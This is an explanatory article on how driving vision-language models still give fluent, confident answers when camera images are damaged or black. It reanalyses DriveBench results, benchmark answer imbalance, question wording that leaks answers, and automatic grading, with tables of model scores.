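# Confident answers from degraded or missing camera input in driving vision-language models

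## How driving models turn camera images into language

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers and companies are adapting these models to driving, where they answer questions about the road, help to plan the car's path and explain manoeuvres. Much of their appeal is that they can produce a sentence about, for example, a cyclist on the left, whereas an ordinary driving network outputs a path and leaves engineers to work out the reasons for it. Such a sentence is useful only if the camera image helped produce it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that some of these models still produce fluent, specific sentences when the image is damaged or entirely black.

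*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) includes one such exchange. The question asks whether an object at position (480, 520) in the front camera's picture is going ahead, turning left or turning right. With the real picture, the model answers that the object appears to be a car in the centre of its lane, facing forward, and so is going ahead. With a black picture, the model gives the same answer without mentioning that the picture is black. It explains that the coordinate lies near the centre of the image, that the object is likely a vehicle on the road, and that the most probable status is going ahead. The model may also be wrong about the location, because frames in the underlying data are 1600 pixels wide and 900 high. If the coordinates are full-size pixels, the point is well to the left of centre.

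### From pixels to the next word

*VGGDrive* (2026), a driving model built on Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-VL-7B, processes camera images in the usual way. A neural network called an image encoder divides each picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers representing its contents. A projection step converts these vectors to the length the language model uses for words. The software also splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. It then joins the image and text vectors into one sequence and passes it to the language model. For a car with six cameras, the sequence contains the vectors from all six pictures, followed by those for the question.

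The language model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Each word of the answer therefore comes from

p(next word | image tokens, question, answer so far).

The formula conditions on the image, but the probabilities need not change when the image does. How much they change depends on training. Developers give the model questions with reference answers and adjust its weights to make those answers more probable, by minimising −log p(answer | image, question). This loss falls whenever the reference answer becomes more probable, whether or not the model used the image.

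If nine in ten answers to some type of question are "going ahead" and two other options split the rest equally, a model that uses only the question can reach an average loss of about 0.57 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for guessing among three equally likely options. Even perfect use of the image could reduce the loss by at most another 0.57 bits, so training gains less from the image when answers are more predictable. A model's *language prior* is what it expects the answer to be from the question's wording and its training text, before using the image.

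When the picture is black, the encoder converts its patches to vectors just as it converts patches of road. The sequence keeps its usual length and format, and the probabilities still sum to one, so the model still produces a word. It produces a refusal such as "I cannot tell, the image is black" only if training made that text more probable than an answer. The prompt can also make a refusal less likely. Xie and colleagues used a standard prompt that described up to six camera images as provided and asked for an explanation with every multiple-choice pick. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, gave open models (ones whose weights anyone can download) a blank picture and got confident driving recommendations in some cases and refusals in others, with no consistency.

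Some driving models do depend on their sensors. *AppleVLM* (2026) describes a system that combines camera images, lidar (laser range measurements), a bird's-eye-view planning input and language. With all four inputs, it reached a driving score of 59.2. With language alone, it scored 2.6, and its route completion dropped from 67.1 to 3.2. With only the cameras removed, it scored 29.8. A system that has to steer through a whole route soon fails without sensors, but one that has to choose among three options about a parked or moving car may still do well. Dependence on the image therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

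### What the words are for

Driving systems first used language to answer questions about a scene. Dolphins, a model from NVIDIA, takes video, text instructions and past control signals as input and answers in text. The more recent *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), from the Qwen Team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, combines question answering, 3D perception and motion planning in one model. When such a model only answers questions, a wrong answer misinforms whoever reads it but does not directly move the car.

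A *driving vision-language-action model* (driving VLA) also outputs a planned path, usually after writing some reasoning. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 survey by Hu, Liu, Wang and colleagues, lists the car's own status, instructions, traffic rules and written scene descriptions as inputs alongside camera images. The car's speed, its recent path and the navigation command are the model's *ego and route inputs*, which it receives as text or numbers.

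Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe the process in two steps. The model receives a context x = (I, e, g), where I is the camera frames, e is the car's motion history and g is textual information. It first generates reasoning c from p(c | x), then a path a from p(a | c, x), where a is a series of points the car should pass through. Because the second step uses x as well as c, the motion history can shape the path directly, without passing through the written reasoning or relying on the cameras.

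How closely the text and the path connect depends on the design:

- AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then its path in a single stream of tokens, using a codebook of physical actions for the path. Each path token follows from everything before it, including the reasoning.
- Alpamayo-1.5, from NVIDIA, writes one sentence that it terms a chain of causation, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side." A separate path generator then works from the language model's output.
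- ORION passes its planner a special planning token's vector in place of the written text.
- OmniDrive's planning component does not take the generated reasoning as input at all.

Language can also explain a decision to a passenger, a remote operator or an investigator. Manalu and colleagues observe that developers commonly offer the model's generated reasoning as the explanation, and their examples include AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1, the predecessor of Alpamayo-1.5. A person can also question a model afterwards. One standard test question asks which actions the car could take because of a given object, why, and with what probability. The answer is even less closely tied to the driving decision than the generated reasoning is, since the model that writes it need not be the one that planned the path.

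### Tasks and datasets

Most of the tests group their questions into four tasks. The table uses the definitions and sample questions of Xie and colleagues. The *ego vehicle* in the table is the car that carries the cameras.

| Task | Subject of the question | Sample question | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What surrounding objects are doing now | What is the moving status of the object? | It appears to be a car and is going ahead |
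| Prediction | Where those objects will go next | Will the object be in the ego vehicle's direction of travel? | No, it is moving another way |
| Planning | What the ego vehicle should do | What action should the ego vehicle take? | Keep going, at a lower speed |
| Behaviour | How the ego vehicle will steer and how fast it will go | Predict the speed and steering of the ego vehicle | Going straight and driving fast |

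Planning questions ask the model for advice, while behaviour questions ask it for a forecast. Behaviour questions are also awkward because a single photograph holds little information about the car's speed. Xie and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, tended to answer "driving fast" when they blurred the picture.

Three datasets recur. nuScenes contains recorded drives with six cameras around the car, along with other sensors. nuPlan contains recorded human driving for developing and testing motion planners. DriveLM adds human-annotated questions and answers to nuScenes scenes, linked in a graph so that a planning question can build on a perception question. Many DriveLM questions identify an object by a tag with the camera's name and the object's coordinates in the image, so a model can infer from the wording alone that the object is, for instance, near the middle of the rear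 view.

### How cameras fail, and what experimenters do instead

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) examines a vehicle camera part by part and classifies the effect of each fault as "altered image" or "no image". Sand and wind can alter the image, while water, ice and condensation can result in no image. Heat and electrical overload can cause either effect. Faults in the image signal processor, the chip that turns raw sensor readings into a picture, can cause it to add noise, distort the geometry or fail to reconstruct the colours.

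Researchers usually make degraded images by damaging good photographs in software, and they call each kind of controlled damage a *corruption*. DriveBench, a test set built by Xie and colleagues, has fifteen. Brightness, darkness, snow, fog and rain imitate weather and light, while water splash and lens obstacle imitate wet or dirty lenses. Three imitate sensor failures: camera crash turns every frame from one camera black, frame lost turns frames black at random, and a third changes the colour saturation. Motion blur and zoom blur imitate the effects of speed. The last three imitate errors between the camera and the computer: flipped bits, a reduced colour palette and heavy video compression.

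These corruptions are useful approximations, some closer than others. The brightness corruption is the nearest to glare, but it brightens every pixel, whereas a low sun washes out one part of the frame and leaves the rest readable.

Studies also differ in how much of the image they remove, which makes their results easy to misread when compared. A degraded image still holds some information, so a model that answers correctly from a foggy picture may have read it well. Six camera views with one blacked out also hold a good deal of information. In the *black-image test*, the experimenter replaces every camera picture with black and asks the usual question, so any correct answer must come from the wording, other inputs or luck. Giving no image at all goes further, because the sequence then contains no image tokens and the language model receives the kind of input it received when it trained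 on plain text.

Researchers' names for these conditions can be misleading. Xie and colleagues call their black-image condition "text-only", and Gangisetty and colleagues call their blank-picture condition "without image", though the models received a picture in both. The distinction matters because Xie and colleagues, in their supplement, found that DriveLM-Agent, a model trained on DriveLM, had different accuracies when all pixels were set to zero and when the image encoder's output was set to zero. With the encoder output zeroed, the model still answered over 90% of DriveLM's perception multiple-choice questions correctly.

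### Correct, grounded and faithful

A *grounded answer* depends on what the image shows and would change if the relevant content changed. An answer can be correct without being grounded. Xie and colleagues asked the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL about the moving status of an object in the rear camera. Given a black image, the model chose the correct option, "going ahead", and explained that the object was in the centre of the image with "no visible indicators of turning or stopping". With the real photograph, it chose the same option but described a car in the lane ahead of the ego vehicle, though this camera points backwards. An automatic grader gave both answers 75 out of 100.

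A model can also use the image and still answer wrongly. Given a clean picture, GPT-4o noted that a pedestrian was moving towards the left of the frame and chose "turn left". The option was wrong because a pedestrian can move across the frame without turning.

An experimenter cannot tell from a single answer which case it belongs to, and has to change the picture and ask again. Gangisetty and colleagues took clear-weather photographs, generated fog, rain and snow versions of the same scenes, and counted how often each of six models changed its yes-or-no answer. PaliGemma 3B, the most responsive, changed its answer for 39.3% of the pairs, and Moondream 2B for 13.4%. There is no obvious ideal percentage, since fog should change the answer about headlights and leave many others unchanged. But 13.4% is low for questions about how to drive in bad weather, and Moondream also strongly tended to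 answer yes whatever the scene.

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) sets a stricter test by pairing two versions of the same question. The true answer stays the same, but the visual evidence is strong in one version and too weak to support an answer in the other, so a model should answer the first and decline the second. The best model without special training answered 67.31% correctly on strong evidence. Only 21.55% of the matched questions met the full standard, which required answering and abstaining correctly and identifying all the relevant evidence. Some drop is expected when requirements are added, but one this large means that accuracy on good images is a poor guide to whether a model meets the other requirements. The extreme case of answering without enough evidence is a *mirage*, in which a model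 treats an absent or unrelated image as its evidence.

An explanation of a driving decision has to match the car's decision as well as the scene. A *faithful explanation* reports what actually produced the decision, while a merely plausible one convinces a human reader. Manalu and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" and then outputs a path. The sentence implies that the pedestrian is a cause of the slowing and that the stated reason contributes to the path.

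An explanation can be grounded and plausible without being faithful, meaning that it does not give the real reason for the planned path. For example, a model may generate the explanation that the car is braking for a pedestrian who is really there, when the car was already braking and the path simply continues its recent speed history. A model may also generate "the road ahead is clear" from a black image and then plan a path based on that sentence. In that case, the explanation gives the real reason for the path, but the reason has no basis in the scene. Ordinary evaluation does not reliably catch either problem because it compares the text with a reference text and the path with a recorded drive, separately. To find out whether one depends on the other, an experimenter has to change the text or the scene and see whether the path changes.

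## The DriveBench experiment: the same questions with clean, damaged and black images

In the DriveBench experiment, Xie and colleagues asked 12 models the same driving questions with the original photographs, with the 15 corruptions and with black frames. They released a preprint in January 2025 and published the final version later that year at ICCV, a computer vision conference. On some questions, several models scored as well with black frames as with photographs, while others lost more than half of their correct answers.

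### The questions and the scoring

The test set starts from 200 keyframes, each a moment of a recorded drive, seen by all six cameras, for which DriveLM has questions and answers. Xie and colleagues took them from DriveLM's training portion, chose them so that the correct answers were more balanced than in DriveLM as a whole, and left out cases too hard even for people. In the January version, they said they favoured cases that GPT-4o interpreted correctly, since a correct answer suggested that a single photograph held enough information. They also kept some that GPT-4o got wrong and people got right. This selection should raise GPT-4o's scores on clean images, and so make any loss with black images easier to see.

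The keyframes come with 1,261 questions: 400 on perception (half of them multiple-choice), 61 on prediction, 600 on planning and 200 on behaviour (all multiple-choice). Xie and colleagues report larger totals of 19,200 images and 20,498 questions. The images show 200 moments from six cameras in 16 versions (one clean and 15 damaged), so the main results are based on 200 moments of driving. Most of the questions are variants that mention or ask about the damage.

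Nine of the models are open and general-purpose: LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2, Phi-3, Phi-3.5, Oryx, and Qwen2-VL with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o is the only commercial model. The two models specialized for driving are DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins. By default, each model received images from a single moment rather than video. If a question concerned one camera, the model received only that camera's image.

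For multiple-choice questions, Xie and colleagues report accuracy, the percentage answered correctly. They also had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, use a written rubric to give answers a mark out of 100, called the *GPT score*. For perception multiple-choice questions, the rubric awards 50 points for the right option and up to 50 for the explanation.

Random guessing among the three options of the perception multiple-choice questions gives 33% accuracy. But "going ahead" is the correct answer to half of the 200 questions, so always choosing it gives 50%. An accuracy near 50% is therefore weak evidence that a model is using the images.

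### Damaged images

Most models' scores barely changed when the images were damaged. GPT-4o's average planning score was 75.75 with clean images and 75.36 across the 15 corruptions. Averaged over all 12 models, the planning score was 51.9 with clean images and 52.2 with damaged ones. Prediction scores fell from 40.7 to 37.8.

To check that the damage made the task harder, Xie and colleagues gave the multiple-choice questions to people. On perception, people got 93.3% right with clean images. Their accuracy fell to 33.3% in fog and 40% with zoom blur, and averaged 60.9% across the 15 corruptions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 59.0% to an average of 56.7%, so people's lead over it shrank from about 34 points to about 4.

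The human test used only 15 of the 200 keyframes. Every human accuracy in the supplement is a multiple of one fifteenth, so 93.3% means 14 correct answers out of 15. A 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 99% for that result and about 15% to 58% for the fog result of 5 out of 15. Fog clearly lowered accuracy, but the sample is too small to rank the corruptions by severity. The main paper gives human accuracy on behaviour questions as 69.5%, which is impossible with 15 questions. The supplement's table gives 66.7%, or 10 out of 15.

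GPT-4o's 61.0% in fog does not show that it saw better than people did, because a model that falls back on "going ahead" when it cannot make out a car scores near 50%. A person who cannot make out the car has little reason to prefer any of the three options, and scores near 33%.

Some of the resilience does come from what the models see, though. In one example from the supplement, GPT-4o still identified a bus and a pedestrian in an artificially darkened photograph, and recommended switching the headlights on because it was getting dark. It could not have got that from the wording of the question. Accuracy by corruption also suggests that some models used the images, because they did worse when frames went missing. Qwen2-VL-72B scored between 55.5% and 61.5% on perception under 13 of the corruptions, but only 39.0% under camera crash and 29.5% under frame lost, the two that replace frames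 with black. InternVL2, Oryx and LLaVA-NeXT also did worst, or close to worst, when frames went missing.

Some models also made up objects. When asked about the important objects in a scene with some frames lost, GPT-4o listed visible objects, but LLaVA-NeXT and DriveLM-Agent included objects that, according to the DriveBench project page, were not visible in the images. DriveLM-Agent also listed the same white sedan behind the car twice. With water splashed over the lens, most models mentioned traffic signals and pedestrians, which are common on city streets but were not visible in the images.

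### Black images

Xie and colleagues then replaced every image with a black one. GPT-4o's planning score fell from 75.75 to 73.21 and its prediction score from 51.30 to 49.05. On the perception multiple-choice questions, it got 59.0% right with clean images and 59.5% with black ones.

That result is the best known, but it is not typical. The main paper's accuracy table covers seven models, and perception accuracy fell sharply for three of them. The supplement covers all 12, and accuracy also fell for InternVL2, Oryx and DriveLM-Agent, which are missing from the main table. The table below gives perception accuracy (in per cent) and the GPT scores for planning and prediction.

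| Model | Perception, clean | Perception, black | Planning, clean | Planning, black | Prediction, clean | Prediction, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 75.75 | 73.21 | 51.30 | 49.05 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 31.91 | 46.30 | 45.13 | 4.92 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 57.04 | 41.66 | 37.89 | 37.77 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 29.15 | 32.45 | 22.02 | 14.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.26 | 38.85 | 36.98 | 23.98 |
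| Dolphins | 7.0 | 9.0 | 52.91 | 60.98 | 32.66 | 39.98 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 40.0 | 23.0 | 68.71 | 65.24 | 44.33 | 4.70 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 45.27 | 27.58 | 35.07 | 28.36 |
| Oryx | 51.0 | 19.0 | 53.57 | 48.26 | 48.13 | 12.77 |
| InternVL2 | 56.5 | 23.5 | 53.27 | 34.56 | 45.52 | 48.89 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 61.30 | 53.35 | 49.35 | 5.57 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 60.03 | 46.88 | 40.11 | 22.61 |

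Without a picture, half of the models lost 17 points or more on perception. Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, and Phi-3 from 54.5% to 17.5%. Among the six that did not fall, both versions of LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 50%, the score for always answering "going ahead". Dolphins was far below chance throughout. The other three, GPT-4o, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B, scored slightly better than a constant answer, and did equally well with or without a picture.

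When black images replaced the clean ones, the 12-model average for planning fell only from 51.9 to 47.4, and four models improved. The average for prediction fell from 40.7 to 24.4, and four models lost at least 35 points. Xie and colleagues describe the black-image scores as closely aligned with the clean ones across tasks and models, which is fair for planning but too strong for prediction. Planning questions may be easier to answer with general advice, since "Slow down and keep a safe distance" suits most scenes, whereas a prediction question asks which particular object the car should notice first.

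Whether a model needs the image depends on the question as much as on the model. No model kept its scores on every task. Phi-3.5 kept its perception accuracy but lost nearly all of its prediction score, while InternVL2 did the reverse.

### Wrong answers or refusals

When Phi-3's accuracy fell to 17.5%, the model may have been making up wrong answers or declining to answer. Declining would be the right response to a black frame, but both count as errors in the accuracy score. Xie and colleagues did not publish a count of refusals, and their plots of each model's choices omit responses that match none of the options.

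Both 17.5% and 23.5% are well below the 33% expected from random guessing and the 50% from always answering "going ahead". A model that chose an option every time would have had to favour the turns to score that low. It seems more likely that many responses named no valid option, either because the model declined to answer or because its output was malformed.

The prediction scores support this reading for some models. The grader's rubric for those questions gives 30 of 100 points for logic, clarity and grammar, and a fluent made-up answer would earn some of them. Qwen2-VL-72B, Phi-3.5 and DriveLM-Agent averaged between 4.7 and 5.6, so most of their responses probably weren't fluent made-up answers.

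The GPT scores for the perception questions don't always match the accuracy figures. Phi-3's fall in accuracy should have lowered its score by about 18 points, because the rubric gives 50 points for each right option, but its score fell by only 3, from 35.51 to 32.65. InternVL2's score rose from 46.60 to 52.46 while its accuracy fell by 33 percentage points. Either the grader accepted wrong answers, or the accuracy count missed right answers in an unexpected format. The two measures agree for Qwen2-VL-72B, whose score fell by about 17 points when the rubric implied a fall of 18.

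The drops are good evidence that these models' output changed when the image was black, but they do not show whether the models gave false answers or behaved safely. A better test would count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

### How much 200 questions can show

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.59 and n = 200, it is 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 7 points either way. For the difference between two such accuracies measured on separate sets of questions, the interval extends almost 10 points either way.

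GPT-4o answered 118 questions correctly with photographs and 119 with black frames, a gain of half a point. By the calculation above, the data are compatible with a true loss of about 9 points. The margin of error is probably narrower than that, because GPT-4o answered the same questions both times, but its width depends on how many answers flipped between right and wrong, which Xie and colleagues do not report. If 40 did, the standard error of the difference would be √40/200, or 3.2 points. The falls for Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B are 74 and 73 questions, about eight standard errors each and too large to attribute to chance.

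The missing flip count also matters because GPT-4o could reach the same accuracy with both images while giving different answers. It may have used the photograph but misread it, as it did with the pedestrian crossing the frame, and so scored no better than when it guessed. The black-image test shows that the photograph brought GPT-4o no measurable benefit on this question, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o ignored the photograph.

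Even that weaker claim means little for the behaviour questions. They have four options, so random guessing gives 25%, and with 200 questions any score from about 19% to 31% is indistinguishable from guessing. With clean images, GPT-4o scored 25.5%, Phi-3 26.5%, Qwen2-VL-7B 30.0%, InternVL2 27.5%, Qwen2-VL-72B 23.0% and Oryx 21.0%. Half of the models were therefore at chance with clean images, so removing the images could not be expected to lower their scores. GPT-4o's change from 25.5% to 24.0% shows that it could not do the task, but not where its answers came from. Qwen2-VL-72B improved from 23.0% to 36.5% with black images, a rise of 27 questions, which is too large to be sampling error. Perhaps its default answer without a picture happened to match the answer key more often.

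Only DriveLM-Agent was far above chance on behaviour, at 44.0% with photographs, and it fell to 25.5% without them. But the 200 keyframes come from the training portion of DriveLM, the dataset it learned from, so it may well have seen these questions and answers before. Its score could have fallen because it needed the photographs to recognise scenes it had memorised.

GPT scores are also uncertain because another team's run can produce quite different numbers. *DriveRX* (2025), which introduces a driving model trained by reinforcement learning, repeated the DriveBench evaluation with the same grader, GPT-3.5-turbo. It gave GPT-4o 84.82 on planning with clean images, 9 points above the original figure, and a behaviour score nearly 10 points higher. With differences this large, the 2.5 points that GPT-4o lost on planning with black frames could easily be noise, and a true loss several times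 larger could be indistinguishable from it.

In one of two further checks, Xie and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B the two preceding keyframes as well as the current one, so that the input showed movement. The model scored 61.0% with photographs and 51.5% with black frames. They emphasise that 51.5% is still high, but it is almost exactly what a constant answer would score. The gap between clean and black images grew from 2.5 points with one frame to 9.5 with three, so the model probably used some information from the pictures, although a gap of that size is at the edge of what 200 questions can detect.

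The DriveBench paper also reports results for four models on BDD-OIA, a separate dataset where models must name the actions open to the car. The scores are F1, which combines the share of correct actions that the model named with the share of named actions that were correct. When the images were black, Phi-3.5 fell from 29.09 to 15.44, Qwen2-VL-7B from 20.67 to 15.44, and LLaVA-1.5-7B from 27.00 to 17.64. LLaVA-NeXT went from 15.57 to 15.44. Three models scored exactly 15.44 on black images, which suggests that they gave the same fixed response. Phi-3.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B, two of the three models that seemed not to need the image in DriveBench, did need it on BDD-OIA.

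### Whether models can tell that an image is damaged

A model that answers confidently from a badly damaged image may have failed to detect the damage, or may have detected it without adjusting its answer. Xie and colleagues tried to distinguish between these possibilities.

In one experiment, the researchers named the damage in the question, for instance by asking about the important objects "in the snowy day". Accuracy on the perception questions fell for most models. GPT-4o lost 8 points on average and did worse under 14 of the 15 corruptions. LLaVA-NeXT lost almost 20 points on average, and 37 with water on the lens. Reading the responses, the researchers found more admissions of uncertainty, such as that it was "not possible to determine the moving status of the object". The questions offer no option for declining, so an honest admission counts as an error, and lower accuracy can reflect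 better behaviour.

The experiment does not show how much of the caution came from the picture. A model told that the camera has crashed may decline to answer because of those words alone, and Xie and colleagues describe no control in which they named damage that was not there. The results give some reason to suspect that the wording had an effect. Making a picture brighter leaves it fairly readable, yet GPT-4o's score fell 8.7 points when the question mentioned brightness, about as much as when it mentioned fog (9.0). Not every model became more cautious. Qwen2-VL-72B gained 7 points when the question mentioned a camera crash and 11 when it mentioned lost frames, and Phi-3's changes ranged from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 18.

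The other experiment asked the models directly which type of damage the picture had. Oryx and Qwen2-VL-72B did best, identifying 52% correctly on average over the five families of corruption. GPT-4o identified 40%, and the two driving specialists less than 20%. Weather was easier to recognise than most other damage. Qwen2-VL-7B recognised 76.7% of weather corruptions but 22.8% of sensor failures. Poor recognition of sensor failures is a problem for driving because they include lost frames and dead cameras, which leave the least information.

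LLaVA-1.5 is the clearest case of a model that detects damage but doesn't use that information. The 7-billion-parameter version identified 69.7% of weather corruptions and 71.3% of motion blurs, and the 13-billion version identified 61.6% and 79.8%. Yet both scored exactly 50.0% on the perception questions whether the images were clean, damaged or black, and Xie and colleagues confirmed that both models answered "going ahead" whatever the picture showed. Naming the damage changed their accuracy by less than 3 points in nearly every case. LLaVA-1.5 can report fog when asked about it, so information about the picture clearly reaches the part of the model that writes text, but that information does not affect the answer about the car.

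A model that can recognise a blocked lens could in principle report it without prompting, but the models in DriveBench seldom did. To get a warning from such a system, a user has to ask about the image, or a developer has to build that question in.

### Repairing the image before using it

In the conference version, Xie and colleagues propose a method called *Robust Agentic Utilization* (RAU). A VLM identifies the damage in the camera picture and chooses a tool to reverse it, and the repaired picture goes to the rest of the driving system. The tools are copies of AirNet, an image-restoration network, each trained on one of six corruptions: brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur and a reduced colour palette. Training used 600 images, and the VLM was InternVL2. Since weather and light change slowly, the system would need to repeat the identification only when conditions change.

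Xie and colleagues tested RAU on DETR3D and BEVFormer, two networks that locate objects in three dimensions from camera images. They measured performance by the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 100 here. The six corruptions lowered DETR3D's average score from 43.41 to 30.76, and RAU raised it to 34.12. BEVFormer's average score fell from 51.71 to 30.64, and RAU raised it to 35.44. RAU therefore improved the scores on damaged images by about 11% for DETR3D and 16% for BEVFormer (the two percentages are swapped in the paper's running text), recovering roughly a quarter of the loss for each network.

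Nearly all of the gain came from snow, where RAU raised BEVFormer from 16.9 to 41.3 and DETR3D from 17.2 to 39.4. Averaged over the other five corruptions, BEVFormer gained about one point and DETR3D lost slightly. RAU made both networks worse on images with a reduced colour palette, because the restoration network cannot recover the lost colours. InternVL2 recognised motion blur only 17.4% of the time.

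RAU also does not address the original problem. It improves the images that an object detector receives, and Xie and colleagues did not test whether it makes a VLM's explanations depend more on the camera input. They suggest running it in front of a VLM as future work. None of its tools can recover a lost frame, because a black frame contains nothing to restore.

### What researchers have retested since

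The newest of the 12 models dates from 2024, and developers have since replaced most of them. *DriveRX* tests some of the successors on clean and damaged images. With damaged images, planning scores fell from 77.18 to 74.01 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from 82.24 to 78.41 for InternVL3-78B, and from 70.97 to 56.71 for the smaller InternVL3-8B. The DriveRX model fell from 78.63 to 75.53, which the paper presents as robustness to visual damage. That may be true, but the model might also have scored much the same on black images, which *DriveRX* did not test.

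*GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) uses four-option questions to test driving knowledge that varies by region. It compares LLaVA-1.6, Gemma 3, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL on original pictures, blurred pictures and no picture at all. The three stronger models lost 11 to 17 points without an image and only 1 to 4 with a blurred one. The paper attributes this to the models taking in the coarse structure of a scene and rarely depending on fine visual detail. That fits the DriveBench results for Qwen2-VL-72B, which handled all the damaged images but not the black ones. The comparison is imperfect because the no-image prompt in *GeoDrive-Bench* includes a notice that there is no picture and an instruction to use general knowledge, whereas a driving system with a failed camera would get no such notice.

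Gangisetty and colleagues included Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B among their six open models. They excluded every response they could not classify as yes or no. They also left PaliGemma 3B and SmolVLM 2.2B out of their analysis of written reasoning because of what they call restrictive safety guardrails, which presumably means the models would not answer. These exclusions are a reasonable way to get clean percentages, but they also remove refusals, which are the correct response to a blank image.

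*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists several later test sets that use other kinds of damage. USB applies 20 disturbances to unstructured driving situations and grades the reasoning as well as the decision. AWDB uses video of winter driving, and ObsDriveBench combines camera, lidar and radar data from real fog, rain, snow and low light. Recordings of real conditions remove one doubt about DriveBench, whose fog and snow are software effects, but they cannot replace its black-image condition, because even a bad winter video shows part of the road.

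## How test questions and automatic graders hide a missing image

A model can score well without the image if one answer is usually right, if the wording of the question gives away part of the answer, or if the grader rewards fluent text whether or not it is true. Tests of driving models have all of these weaknesses, sometimes in the same question.

### When one answer is usually right

Xie and colleagues found that the steering label is "going straight" in about 78.6% of DriveLM's behaviour questions, and concluded that a model could score above 70% by always choosing it. But each answer combines steering with speed, so this shortcut only gets the steering half right. If several of the four options include "going straight", the model still has to pick a speed. The most common combination of steering and speed covers 189 of the 799 cases (24%) in DriveLM's validation set. DriveLM-Agent, which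 was trained on DriveLM, answered 58.8% of the behaviour questions correctly with the images, so a shortcut scoring 70% probably did not exist.

The answers to the perception questions are more lopsided. Always answering "going ahead" is correct for over 90% of the questions about how objects are moving. Xie and colleagues tested what DriveLM-Agent added beyond that fixed answer by setting either the pixels or the image encoder's output to zero.

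| Input to DriveLM-Agent | Perception accuracy (%) | Behaviour accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real pictures | 95.6 | 58.8 |
| Pixels set to zero | 64.9 | 28.2 |
| Encoder output set to zero | 90.7 | 35.9 |
| Random guessing | 27.6 | 23.4 |

On perception, the model scored about five points higher with the pictures than with an input that had no visual information. A reader who saw only the 95.6% score would think the model read traffic very well.

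The 26-point gap between the two ways of removing the picture is harder to explain. Neither input contains any information about the scene, so the gap must come from how the model reacts to unusual input. A black picture still passes through the encoder and produces vectors, probably unlike any in the model's training, and these may have disrupted its default answer. A large fall in accuracy on the black-image test therefore does not prove that a model had been using the photographs, and this disruption may partly explain some of the falls in DriveBench, such as Phi-3's.

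BDD-X, another dataset that pairs driving with text, is imbalanced in a similar way to DriveLM. Most of the car's actions in it are stopping or driving forward, and a small share are turns.

Always answering "going ahead" scores 50% on perception with DriveBench's more balanced selection of questions, down from over 90%. Xie and colleagues deliberately kept "going ahead" as the most common answer because it is the most common case on real roads. "Going straight" likewise remained the steering label for a little over half of the behaviour questions.

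A constant answer therefore still beats random guessing, but scoring by *balanced accuracy* would remove that advantage. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies computed separately for each correct answer. *CoVLM-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test set that pairs a car's camera with a roadside one, reports it for driving commands. On DriveBench's perception questions, a constant "going ahead" would get 100% on the going-ahead cases and 0% on each of the two kinds of turn, for a balanced accuracy of 33%.

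Resampling also does not remove patterns within subsets of the data. Even if turns and straight driving were equally common overall, cars in the middle of the front camera's view might still mostly be going ahead, so a model could guess the answer from a question that mentions that position.

### What the wording gives away

One DriveLM perception question asks about an object in the back camera at (0.5443, 0.5639), where each coordinate runs from 0 to 1. That is slightly right of and below the centre of the image, where a car following in the same lane would appear. Anyone familiar with the view from a car could guess the answer "going ahead" without seeing the image.

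To see whether models guess this way, Xie and colleagues mapped the answers that Qwen2-VL-7B gave with black images. Each camera had its own map, with a dot at each object's coordinates coloured by the model's answer. The images were identical, so any pattern on the maps must come from the wording of the questions. The model's accuracy of 56.5% also suggests that it used the wording. Always answering "going ahead" would be right 100 times out of 200. The model was right 113 times, so it must have correctly chosen a turn at least 13 times without seeing anything.

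In a more direct test, reported in the supplement, Xie and colleagues removed the coordinates from the question, drew a red box around the object in the photograph, and asked about the object inside the box. Blacking out the image then removed the box too, so the model had no information about where the object was. On blacked-out images, the model scored 56.5% when the question included coordinates. Without them, it scored 50.0% and answered "going ahead" every time. On the real photographs, it scored 59.0% with coordinates and 56.0% with the box.

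The model scored 6.5 points above the constant answer with the coordinates alone, 6 points above it with the photograph and a box, and 9 points above it with the photograph and coordinates. The coordinates helped this model about as much as the photograph did. The differences amount to a dozen or so questions and come from one model, so their exact sizes are uncertain, but the fall to a constant answer is hard to explain unless the model had been using the coordinates.

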